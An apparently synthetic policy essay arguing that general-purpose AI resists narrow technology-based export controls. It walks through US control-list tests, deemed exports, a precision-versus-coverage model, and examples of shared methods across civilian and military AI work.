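# Why general-purpose AI resists narrow technology-based security controls

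## How governments control technology, and what makes AI general-purpose

An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most are technology-based, meaning that they apply to an item because of its technical characteristics, regardless of who holds it or what they want it for. Governments have long applied such controls to machine tools, sensors, chemicals and rocket parts, and some have recently tried to extend them to artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers and policy analysts argue that this cannot work, because the methods that train a weapon to recognise a tank also train a phone to recognise a face. A restriction on those methods would therefore cover nearly all of the field or almost none of it.

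The American system illustrates well how the controls operate because its rules are public and very detailed. Many other exporting states keep similar lists and coordinate them through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Control lists

Two US departments handle most export licensing. The State Department licenses exports of weapons such as tanks and missiles. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses exports of less sensitive military items and "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, whose ten categories run from nuclear materials to space vehicles. Each category has separate groups for equipment, production gear, materials, software and technology. "Technology" here means only the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether on a blueprint or in conversation.

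One entry, 2A226, covers valves that meet three conditions set out in BIS's *Part 772*, the chapter of definitions in the export regulations. The valve must have a nominal size of 5 mm or more, a bellows seal, and a body made of or lined with aluminium, aluminium alloy, nickel, or a nickel alloy containing more than 60% nickel by weight. Valves like this can handle the corrosive uranium gas in an enrichment plant, but none of the conditions concerns uranium or the buyer. An engineer can check them with a calliper and a materials certificate, and the result is the same whether the buyer is a dairy or a weapons laboratory.

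A valve that meets all three conditions needs a licence for the destinations to which BIS applies the entry. An item that no entry covers falls into a residual class, EAR99, and usually ships without a licence. A few entries on the existing list depend on an item's purpose. The entry for military aircraft, for example, contains no performance figure, and whether it applies depends on whether the maker designed the aircraft for military use.

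### "Required" and "specially designed"

Controlling only hardware would achieve little if a firm could email the drawings for a listed valve abroad. The controls therefore also cover software and know-how, but only when these are closely enough tied to a listed item. Two legal tests determine whether the tie is close enough.

Know-how and some software are controlled only if they are "required", meaning "peculiarly responsible" for bringing a product up to the controlled level. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. With production techniques A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz. Adding D and E takes the product past 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology. The manufacturer also needs A, B and C to make the faster version, but they are not controlled because they serve the slower version just as well.

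"Specially designed" is a two-step test for parts, accessories and software. The first step covers anything whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, and any part or software for use in or with a listed item. The second step excludes much of this: screws and washers, whatever they are for; parts equivalent to those already in production for an unlisted product; and, most importantly for AI, parts or software developed as general-purpose, with no particular product or type of product in mind. This last exclusion applies only if the makers can prove their intent with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts.

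BIS uses a garage door opener as an example of an item that fails the "peculiarly responsible" standard. One entry covers devices that set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal to another machine, and somebody could wire it to a bomb. But it is not specially designed for detonation, because its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonation equipment usually needs.

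Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would in most cases fail the "required" test, even where the finished model that uses them is controlled. Like techniques A, B and C, they help to make the sensitive product and thousands of others. This is an analyst's interpretation rather than an official ruling, and Brockmann adds that states interpret the tests differently and that many are unsure how to apply them to AI. The reasoning is still persuasive, because both tests depend on a contribution peculiar to the listed item, and a general method makes none. A government that wants to control such a method therefore has to list the method itself.

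### Catch-all controls

Even a long list omits most of what a weapons programme buys, since much of that is ordinary equipment. In the early 1990s the United States therefore added catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items bound for a forbidden use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes these from controls on listed items and controls on named buyers. The main forbidden uses under the US rules are nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Many states also apply a catch-all to military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo.

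The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and so does deliberately avoiding finding out. If a deal has odd features, known in the trade as red flags, the exporter must resolve the suspicion before shipping. BIS can also inform a company that a particular transaction needs a licence, even if the item is on no list, and the company may not then proceed without one.

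Related rules govern what Americans do, regardless of the item. CSET points out that an American who helps a foreign biological weapons programme breaks the law even if all the software involved is foreign or freely available online. The discussion of application-based criteria covers how well such controls cope with AI.

Governments often combine the approaches. BIS already required licences to send advanced AI chips to many destinations, based on the chips' technical parameters. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 adds a control on use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it covers data centres that use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) explained that a company that cannot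 import the chips could otherwise rent them in a third country.

### How a listing reaches a university laboratory

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can be a release, and so can letting the person inspect equipment, if the inspection reveals the technology. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, notes that permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, but most foreign students do.

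On its own, this would make an American engineering department almost impossible to run. US universities had more than 1.2 million foreign students in 2018, about 539,000 of them in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Yet from 2014 to 2018, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2020), the State Department approved only 469 licence applications from universities and BIS only 504, and those figures include applications for ordinary shipments abroad.

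The main reason is presumably the exemption for fundamental research. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The regulations do not cover technology and software that arise from such research and that the researchers intend to publish, nor do they cover anything already public or the content of catalogue courses. In its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), BIS asked for comments on which emerging technologies to control, with neural networks and computer vision among the candidates, and said it did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

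A listing can still affect a university. The exemption protects the results of open research, but a laboratory also receives material from outside and keeps some material private. Suppose a company lends a computer-vision group some unpublished source code that is on the control list, and one of the group's doctoral students is a foreign citizen. The group may publish its paper freely, but showing the student the company's code is still a deemed export, because BIS excludes from the exemption any controlled technology released in order to conduct the research.

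Or suppose the group publishes its paper but keeps its training code private, perhaps with a start-up in mind. The code is then subject to the regulations, but it needs a licence only if an entry on the list covers it or some other restriction applies. As long as no entry describes ordinary machine-learning code, the decision has little effect on the group. Once such an entry exists, the group may need permission to show the code to some of its own members. The wording of the list therefore matters even to people who think of themselves as publishing everything.

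Researchers can also lose the exemption through a contract. A sponsor may briefly review a manuscript to protect a patent or to check that it contains none of the sponsor's confidential information. But if the researchers agree to restrict publication, the work no longer qualifies until the restriction ends. University representatives told GAO that Defense Department staff misunderstood the term "fundamental research", and the department acknowledged that some of its officials had interpreted the rules inconsistently.

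### Method, model, application

Export law sorts AI work into software and technology. To explain why general-purpose AI resists narrow controls, it is more useful to distinguish the technique, the system trained with it, and the task people use the system for.

To build a program that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, engineers train a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. They feed it pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects, measure how far the network's boxes are from the human ones, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Nothing in this procedure is specific to vehicles, so the same code produces a tumour detector if engineers use medical scans instead of aerial photographs.

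Training on the aerial photographs produces the model, which consists of the final values of those numbers, called the model weights, and the formula they belong to. The model is much more specific than the method. It finds vehicles in aerial images but is no use on a medical scan unless someone retrains it.

The application is what someone does with the model. A city's traffic office can run the model on drone footage to time the lights at a junction, and an artillery unit can run a copy with identical weights on drone footage to pick targets.

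In this example, the sensitive part comes late in the process. An inspector who saw only the method would learn nothing about its purpose. One who saw the trained model would learn something, but not enough to know whether it was meant for a traffic office or an artillery unit. The purpose of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is even harder to judge because a single trained model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a chemistry paper. Such a model is general-purpose, meaning that people can use it for many unrelated tasks without training it again. Training at least narrowed the vehicle finder's range of uses, but a language model's range stays wide until someone types a request.

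### General-purpose and dual-use

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set it out in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They wanted to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few key inventions, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. They described such a technology as pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input, and as having a lot of room for technical improvement. They also said it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that advances in it make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. For instance, a better electric motor leads to new machine tool designs.

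Machine learning appears to fit this description well. Hospitals, banks and farms all use it, and it keeps improving. A better image-recognition method leads to new products in both radiology and crop spraying.

Being dual-use is different from being general-purpose. A dual-use technology has both a civilian use and a military or otherwise harmful one, regardless of how many uses it has or how widely they spread. A gas centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, is dual-use but not general-purpose. It can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and hardly anyone has a reason to own one apart from the makers of those products and a few producers of special isotopes. A licence requirement for centrifuges therefore burdens very few people, whereas one for electric motors, which armies also use, would burden nearly everyone.

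General-purpose technologies can still be controlled. Computers are as general-purpose as anything in the economy, yet BIS lists some of them. The entry covers only machines above a set level of "adjusted peak performance", a measure of how fast a machine adds and multiplies 64-bit numbers. A list can work for a general-purpose technology if some measurable feature distinguishes the few sensitive items from the many harmless ones. The dispute is over whether AI has such a feature and, if so, whether it is found in AI's methods, in its trained models or only in its applications.

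## The argument, premise by premise

The claim that AI has no feature on which a control list could rely comes down to four premises:

1. Sensitive and harmless AI work use the same methods.
2. Officials must write a control in advance and in technical terms.
3. A description of a method covers every use of that method.
4. Adding features to narrow the description leaves out most sensitive work, and developers can easily design around it.

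If all four premises are true, a technology-based control on AI is either sweeping or trivial. Officials who restrict a method burden every hospital and bank that uses it, but if they add conditions until the control covers only a handful of projects, the developers of those projects can avoid it by changing a detail.

### Five test projects

The premises are easier to judge against particular pieces of research. These five projects are invented, but laboratories do similar work.

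- Project A is a faster algorithm for "attention", the step in which a language model works out how much each word in a text bears on the others. It would make almost every large model cheaper to train and run.
- Project B re-identifies vehicles in aerial images, meaning that it works out whether a car in one picture is the same car as in another. The researchers test it on public traffic data.
- Project C is a model that designs proteins. Its makers trained it on public databases of protein sequences.
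- Project D is a training recipe that makes language models better at proving theorems. The model attempts many proofs, a program checks them, and training reinforces whatever worked.
- Project E is target recognition software for a named missile, which a company is writing under a military contract.

*Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calls a project sensitive if it could feasibly lead to a direct and predictable impact on national security. By that standard, E is sensitive and A probably is not. A would save a weapons laboratory as much on computing as anyone else, but its effect on security would be indirect.

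The other three are harder, because specialists could reasonably disagree about whether their possible security uses are direct and predictable enough. An army could use B to follow a car through a city. Somebody might use C to design a toxin instead of an enzyme. The recipe in D might also work for training a model to break into computers, because a program can check whether a break-in has worked.

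### Who makes the argument

Carrick Flynn's CSET report *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) comes closest to the four premises. It compares general-purpose AI software to a "machinist shop" in which people make specialised tools. This software consists of libraries that companies publish for free and learning algorithms that are often decades old. Flynn opposes controls on it but considers them reasonable for particular tools, such as surveillance software. Existing entries for "specially designed" software can already cover many of these tools, in Flynn's view, and project E would be an obvious case.

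Flynn also assumed that each finished tool serves one narrow purpose. That was a fair description of most AI in early 2020, but a large language model is a finished tool with many uses, which makes the distinction between general software and specific tools much harder to apply.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, make a broader case in *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), which also covers microelectronics, synthetic biology and quantum computing. Their committee concluded that American policy still assumes strategic technologies are discrete and have well-defined purposes, and that the government can no longer depend on identifying specific, narrow areas to restrict. They warn that because technologies now have so many uses, listing the "critical" ones may produce "overly broad technology areas". They recommend starting instead from threats,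 by asking who is trying to use a technology against the United States and how.

The committee wanted to protect military applications of AI even where the basic technology needs no protection. Yet it also said it was almost impossible to protect an important technology by controlling only the final application, since others can usually reach the same result from the same shared foundations. These positions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the best reading is that secrecy can protect the details of one country's missile software but can't prevent another country from writing its own.

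In *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) call AI a general-purpose technology but argue against controls mainly on other grounds. They argue that controls work only if the countries imposing them dominate the market, and that the United States has a clear monopoly over few components of AI. They add that algorithms fit on a thumb drive and can leave through any internet connection, and point out that export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption.

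They also warn about costs. The United States put communications satellites and their components on its munitions list in 1999, and its share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. This is weak evidence because, going by those dates, the listing came only in the last year of the decline.

People often conflate these arguments. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), a paper on making AI models harder to misuse, summarises Flynn as saying that controls would fail because people could evade them the way they pirate software, and that controls would also harm innovation. Flynn does discuss piracy, but the machine shop comparison does not depend on it. Suppose only one country had machine learning and could prevent any copy of the software from leaking. A licence requirement for object-detection methods would still apply to tumour detectors as well as missiles.

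A technology can also be easy to define but hard to control. An official could define the software in project E by naming the missile, but a spy could still steal it on a thumb drive, and a rival might already have something as good. Agreements with allies can help when other countries make the same product, and better security can help prevent theft, but neither helps an official define the technology.

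Flynn does recommend controlling the equipment for making AI chips, and that control is itself sweeping because the machines produce chips for every purpose. But the machines are enormous, and a few firms in allied countries make nearly all of them. Flynn accepts the breadth because the aim is to keep China dependent on those countries for its chips. The sweeping-or-trivial argument matters only to a government that wants to separate missiles from tumour detectors, which is unnecessary if the goal is to hold back a rival's whole AI industry.

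### Shared methods

Projects B and E both have to find a vehicle in an image, so the two teams would probably start from the same published network designs and train them in much the same way. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper on chip controls, gives the similar example of a model for finding illegal fishing vessels, which can also find military ones. *Mind the Gap* (2024), on AI in military surveillance and targeting, makes the stronger claim that AI systems contain no distinctive software or hardware that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing, and that only the data they learn from is unique to them.

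Some military AI, however, has no civilian counterpart. The National Academies give target acquisition and decisions to attack as examples in a footnote. Project E's application is one such case, since no civilian firm needs software that recognises tanks from a missile in flight, but its methods may be shared with civilian work. The software has to cope with camouflage, poor images and a small on-board computer, and the techniques for doing so might be specific to weapons or might come directly from self-driving cars. How much military and civilian methods overlap is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could differ between branches of AI.

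### Writing the rule in advance

Control lists use technical specifications because exporters have to know before shipping whether an item needs a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable models, sets out four requirements for a good legal definition. It should make clear whether a given case falls under it, be easy to apply, be flexible, and cover exactly the cases the rule's purpose requires. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to define in advance which development work a rule should cover, and warns that regulators may widen their definitions over time.

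Many legislators avoid the problem by leaving the definition out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 58% of the instruments in its sample impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Companies and courts then have to decide what the rule covers. Most of the definitions the paper did find describe what a model produces rather than what it can do.

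The premise is also false for catch-all controls, which depend on an item's use and need no technical description. A commentator quoted in the trade newsletter WTTL describes them as a neglected option for AI.

A government can also control a product by name. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person worldwide. A name is precise and needs no technical description. But officials can name only a model they already know about, and the name does not cover an equally capable model from another company. These alternatives give a government other ways to control AI, but they do not show that it can write a good technical description.

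### Broad descriptions

The third premise is true almost by definition. An entry for "neural networks that recognise objects in images" would cover projects B and E. It would also cover the civilian uses that Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) lists, such as describing paintings to people with poor sight and helping driverless cars navigate. The National Academies call a shared foundation for many applications a "platform", and conclude that restricting one causes widespread problems for everything else built on it.

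A broad entry is not necessarily a heavy burden in practice, though. It may require licences only for certain destinations, and officials may interpret it narrowly. Brookings notes that BIS would not necessarily have adopted the widest reading of the ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that arguably covered most advanced AI. American rules also largely exempt research intended for publication.

Limiting the destinations helps a company that sells mostly to allies, but it helps a university much less, because showing controlled code to a foreign student can count as an export. Brookings cites figures from 2021 that put foreign nationals at 74% of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72% of those in computer and information sciences.

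The exemption for published research creates the opposite problem. The team behind project A would publish its algorithm, so the entry would not apply, and a foreign weapons laboratory could download it. With that exemption, a broad entry covers only work that its owners keep private. Such work may include valuable company code, but not most of the field's basic methods.

### Narrow descriptions

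Suppose officials respond by adding conditions. The entry now covers only neural networks that re-identify vehicles, have more than 100 million parameters, and were trained on images taken from above 1,000 metres. Project B might meet these conditions, but its team could escape the entry by using images taken from 900 metres. Project E would not meet them, because it recognises types of target rather than following individual vehicles. Most other sensitive work would also fall outside the entry.

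*Whack-a-Chip* describes this kind of evasion in hardware. When the United States restricts chips above a certain performance level, Chinese AI companies use chips just below it, and tightening the limit starts the cycle again. Researchers may be able to avoid controls just by describing their work differently. JASON examined a US Department of Energy list of critical technologies and found that researchers could present some projects as either robotics or AI, only one of which was subject to additional controls.

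A narrow description can still work when it specifies the same features that make the item dangerous. JASON notes that a clock must be small and use little power, as well as be precise, to be a security concern. An entry with all three conditions would be hard to evade, because a maker could build a bulkier clock to avoid the control, but it would no longer suit the military purpose.

The fourth premise depends on whether AI has any technical feature that sensitive projects need and cannot easily change. The altitude of the training images is not such a feature. The leading candidates are the amount of computation used in training and the measured abilities of the finished model.

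*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggests combining different kinds of criteria. A definition based on one technique tends to cover harmless systems, such as game-playing programs that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while missing risky systems built in other ways. Listing many techniques makes the definition broader still. Adding an application, such as facial recognition, makes it more precise. This seems right, but an official who relies on the application for precision is no longer using a purely technical definition.

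### Research comes before its applications

Even a perfect description of a research project may not reveal whether it is sensitive. JASON describes the applications of early research as "notional", because researchers usually replace them with others. Its example is work on steering electromagnetic waves through specially structured materials. Some researchers hoped to make an invisibility cloak, which would have had obvious military uses. Large cloaks proved unfeasible, but the design software and patterning techniques later helped engineers build antennas for 5G phones. If officials had restricted the research at the start because of the cloak, they might well have delayed the antennas.

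JASON recommends considering a project's technology readiness level, which starts at 1 for exploratory research and rises as the work gets closer to a working product. A military use may seem apparent at level 1 or 2, but researchers can usually demonstrate its significance only at levels 5 and 6, after considerable investment. Project D is near the bottom of this scale, and project E is much higher. The time between the early and later levels may be shorter in AI than in materials science, because other people can run published code the day it comes out.

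David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a general version of this problem. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, many people have an interest in keeping it as it is. The National Academies likewise say that a technology has often spread too widely to control by the time people see that it needs controlling. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains and criticises Collingridge's argument.

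The law review article argues that experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, because regulators have often coped with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. For example, regulators who may not understand a new engine still know what its exhaust fumes do. This is encouraging for project C, because toxins harm people in known ways whatever software designed them. It is less encouraging for projects A and D, because the article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hardest to manage.

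JASON concluded that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American academic research, should judge projects one at a time, because projects in the same sub-field can carry very different risks. NSF drew on this advice when it designed its review process (NSF 2024). A reviewer who reads the whole proposal for project D will know much more than an official with a list, but still cannot know what people will eventually do with the recipe.

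### Precision and coverage

Let x be a technical description, such as "a neural network that recognises objects in images", and suppose that a rule depends on x alone. The rule cannot separate the sensitive projects that fit x from the harmless ones, so its precision among them cannot exceed P(sensitive | x), the probability that a project is sensitive given that it fits x. If the rule covers several descriptions, its precision is the average of their probabilities, weighted by the number of projects that fit each, and so cannot exceed the highest of these probabilities.

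Bayes' theorem relates this probability to how common the description is:

P(sensitive | x) = P(sensitive) × P(x | sensitive) / P(x)

Suppose each method is equally common in sensitive and harmless projects. Then P(x | sensitive) equals P(x), and the formula reduces to the base rate, P(sensitive), for every x, so the description provides no information about whether a project is sensitive. A rule that flags half of the field will on average catch half of the sensitive projects, no better than choosing at random.

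In a hypothetical field of 10,000 projects, 200 are sensitive, a base rate of 2%. JASON expects the sensitive share of NSF-funded academic research to be small but gives no figure. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule based on | Projects flagged | Sensitive | Harmless | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad technical description | 8,000 | 190 | 7,810 | 2.4% | 95% |
| Narrow technical description | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 4% |
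| Application | 400 | 120 | 280 | 30% | 60% |

The broad rule is barely better than choosing projects at random, since 8,000 random projects would include about 160 sensitive ones. The narrow rule is usually right but misses 192 of the 200 sensitive projects. The application rule misses 80 and still flags more than two harmless projects for each sensitive one. It also assumes that officials can find out what a project is for. Even so, it is the only rule that catches most of the sensitive work without flagging most of the field.

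High precision is difficult mainly because sensitive projects are rare. In the example, there are 49 harmless projects for each sensitive one, so for half the projects a rule flags to be sensitive, sensitive projects must be 49 times as likely as harmless ones to meet its criterion. They are about 1.2 times as likely to fit the broad description, 21 times as likely to meet the application criterion, and 196 times as likely to fit the narrow description.

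A rule with low precision can still be worth having. The broad rule flags about 41 harmless projects for each sensitive one. Assuming it prevents the harm, it is worthwhile if missing a sensitive project is more than about 41 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. That could easily be true if the leader of a flagged project only has to fill in a short form, but if foreign students have to leave the laboratory, the sensitive projects would have to be very dangerous.

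### The strong and weak theses

The strong reading of "sweeping or trivial" is that no useful technical line exists. The weak reading is that officials lose a lot of coverage for each gain in precision, but some lines may still be worth drawing.

The results for the broad and narrow rules in the table are compatible with both theses, which disagree about how well rules of intermediate breadth would perform. Suppose the 10 projects flagged by the narrow rule are among the 8,000 flagged by the broad rule, and the other 182 sensitive projects are spread evenly through the remaining 7,990. If officials widened the narrow rule to flag 400 projects, it would catch only about 17 sensitive ones, for a precision of 4% and a coverage of 8%. In that case, the strong thesis would be correct for any practical purpose.

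But sensitive work might cluster around certain techniques. A technical rule that flagged 400 projects might then catch 60 sensitive ones. Its precision would be 15% and its coverage 30%, each half that of the application rule. Some governments might still prefer the technical rule, because inspectors can check which techniques a project uses more easily than what its developers intend.

The strong thesis needs much more support than the weak one. It requires that methods be shared almost completely and that sensitive projects be able to change any technical feature easily, so a single feature they could not easily change would refute it. The weak thesis requires only that sharing be extensive and that narrowing a rule have serious drawbacks. *Mind the Gap* comes close to the strong thesis in denying that AI has any distinctive software or hardware. The National Academies are more cautious,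 saying that protecting AI broadly is unlikely to be possible. Flynn considers controls on general methods unlikely to succeed but supports controls on some trained systems.

Both theses could therefore be right, at different layers of AI work. For projects A and D, an official has little to describe except a method, and a line based on technical criteria is likely to work poorly. Projects B and C also produce trained models, which an official could test. Project E's military contract already identifies the work as sensitive, whatever methods the company uses.

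## How far AI methods are shared between harmless and sensitive uses

The claim that sensitive and harmless AI work use the same methods is easiest to support for network design. Over the past decade a single design, the transformer, has spread from language into most other branches of AI, and researchers in otherwise unrelated fields now work with very similar code.

### One design for text, proteins, images and weather

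*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a way to translate English into German and French. The transformer first cuts its input into pieces called tokens, which in text are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector.

Then comes attention, the step that project A speeds up. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would help to interpret the token, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is that information. The network compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and turns each result into a weight:

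w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The product q_i · k_j is large when the query and key match, d is the number of entries in each, and the denominator makes the weights for token i add up to 1. The new vector for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

To interpret "it" in the sentence "The nurse put the vial in the fridge because it was warm," a trained network might produce scores (the exponents in the formula) of 2 for "vial" and 0 for "nurse" and "fridge". Ignoring the other words, the weights are about 0.79 for "vial" and 0.11 each for "nurse" and "fridge", so the new vector for "it" contains mostly information about the vial. A small ordinary network then processes each vector separately. The model repeats these two steps many times, and a last layer turns the vectors into a prediction, such as the next word of the translation.

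Nothing in the formula refers to words. The same arithmetic works on any data that someone can cut into pieces and write as vectors, and researchers soon tried other kinds:

- For proteins, Rives and colleagues (2021) used amino acids as tokens. In *Biological Structure and Function Emerge from Scaling Unsupervised Learning to 250 Million Protein Sequences*, they hid some of the amino acids in each sequence and trained a transformer to fill them in. The trained network's vectors turned out to contain information about the proteins' three-dimensional structure, although nobody had given it any structures.
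- For images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into small squares and treated the squares as words, hence their title, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens.
- For weather, Bi and colleagues (2023), a team at Huawei, used blocks of the atmosphere. They trained their system, Pangu-Weather, on 39 years of global data and described it in *Accurate Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting with 3D Neural Networks*. In their tests it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system.

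The designers had to adapt the transformer to each subject. Attention by itself ignores order, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore add each token's position, in the sentence for text or in the grid for images. The Huawei team also added terms specific to the Earth, because air behaves differently near the poles than at the equator.

The drawback of the general design is that it needs more training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformer did worse than networks built specially for images when both learned from about a million pictures, and overtook them only with far larger collections. Enough data can apparently replace much of what specialists used to build into a network by hand.

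These adaptations are small compared with what stays the same. Attention compares every token with every other, so an input of n tokens needs n² scores, and doubling the input's length quadruples the work. A faster algorithm for attention, like the one in project A, would therefore help the translator, the protein model and the weather forecaster. A control-list entry written around attention would cover all three.

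### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

All four of these systems are civilian, so they show only that sensitive work could use the same methods. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, offers evidence about whether it does. *Computer-Vision Research Powers Surveillance Technology* (Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) traced papers from a long-running conference to the patents that later drew on them. *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a summary on the Australian science news site Scimex, puts the collection at more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents.

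The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to a press release from Nature Asia. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, the researchers found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The data covered faces and limbs, people shopping or at group events, and the homes, streets and offices where people spend their time. The papers often called people "objects", which makes a possible use in surveillance harder to notice.

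The percentages need careful interpretation because extracting data about people is a much wider category than surveillance. It includes driverless cars detecting pedestrians and physiotherapy apps tracking knees. Companies also patent many things they never build. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, so it partly reflects the growth of the field. The links from papers to patents are still good evidence for the premise, because they connect specific open research to specific sensitive products. Sharing in this field has also always gone both ways. Computer vision developed partly to find targets and gather intelligence, and civilian researchers took over much of that work.

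The study also complicates the earlier precision calculation, which assumed that only 2% of projects were sensitive. If a government regarded any extraction of data about people as sensitive, about 90% of computer-vision papers would qualify, and a rule restricting the whole field would be quite precise. Under JASON's standard of a direct and predictable impact on national security, far fewer papers would qualify, and the same rule would have low precision. Extensive sharing therefore makes a broad rule imprecise only if the government defines sensitive work fairly narrowly.

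Project B would be hard to classify under either standard. Its researchers use traffic data and may be thinking only of congestion, but a system that recognises the same car in two pictures is a tracking system. A company that wanted to patent such a system for the police could cite their paper as it is.

### Reversing the objective of a drug-discovery model

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) shows that a tool built for a narrow purpose is not necessarily safer than a general design like the transformer. Urbina and colleagues worked for a small American company that used machine learning to propose molecules for new medicines. Its software rewarded candidates that seemed likely to treat a disease and penalised those that seemed likely to be poisonous.

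When a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about misuse, the researchers reversed the software's objective so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours it proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not make any of them. They wrote that they had worked in the field for years without seriously considering that their software could be misused this way.

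The experiment produced only computer predictions, some of which may have been wrong. Making a weapon would still require equipment, skill in chemistry, and ingredients, some of which are restricted by law. The experiment therefore shows less about how easy it is to make a chemical weapon than about how similar the software is for designing medicines and poisons. A company needs a way to predict toxicity in order to screen for it, and someone looking for a poison could use the same component.

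An official who inspected the company's methods before and after the change would have found them almost identical. The tool was narrow, since it handled only molecules, but that did not make it harmless. Project C poses the same problem. A model that designs proteins cannot guide a missile or read an X-ray, but its harmless and harmful uses within biology may differ only in what the user asks it to optimise.

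### Abilities that arrive with general skill

In 2020, Flynn could still treat a trained system as the point at which a general method became a specific tool, because training then mostly required enormous datasets that people had labelled by hand for one task. Flynn wrote that a system could not learn to do anything without specific data. Someone who wanted a tank detector, for example, had to collect pictures of tanks. The purpose was clear from the dataset, and the finished model could do little else.

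Large language models do not need task-specific labels for most of their training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of ordinary text. This text covers subjects such as law, chemistry and programming, so predicting it well requires some competence in all of them. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

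An exception already existed when Flynn wrote. The same report mentions an AI research non-profit that had declined to release one of its trained models because of concerns about misuse. This was OpenAI, and the model was GPT-2, a language model that could summarise, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task, though it did so mostly badly. It was reasonable then to regard GPT-2 as an oddity, but in 2026 the most capable models are all of this type, and some of the most sensitive abilities in AI have appeared in them.

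#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

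Anthropic attributed these abilities to general skill, calling them "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". "Agentic" here means able to pursue a task over many steps, running programs and reacting to the results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, also lists improvements in many other areas, including software engineering, reasoning, computer use and research assistance.

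The explanation is technically plausible. To find a flaw, a programmer has to read code closely, work out what it does with unexpected input, and notice where that differs from what its author intended. Debugging requires the same skills, so a company that sells a programming assistant has good reason to train for them.

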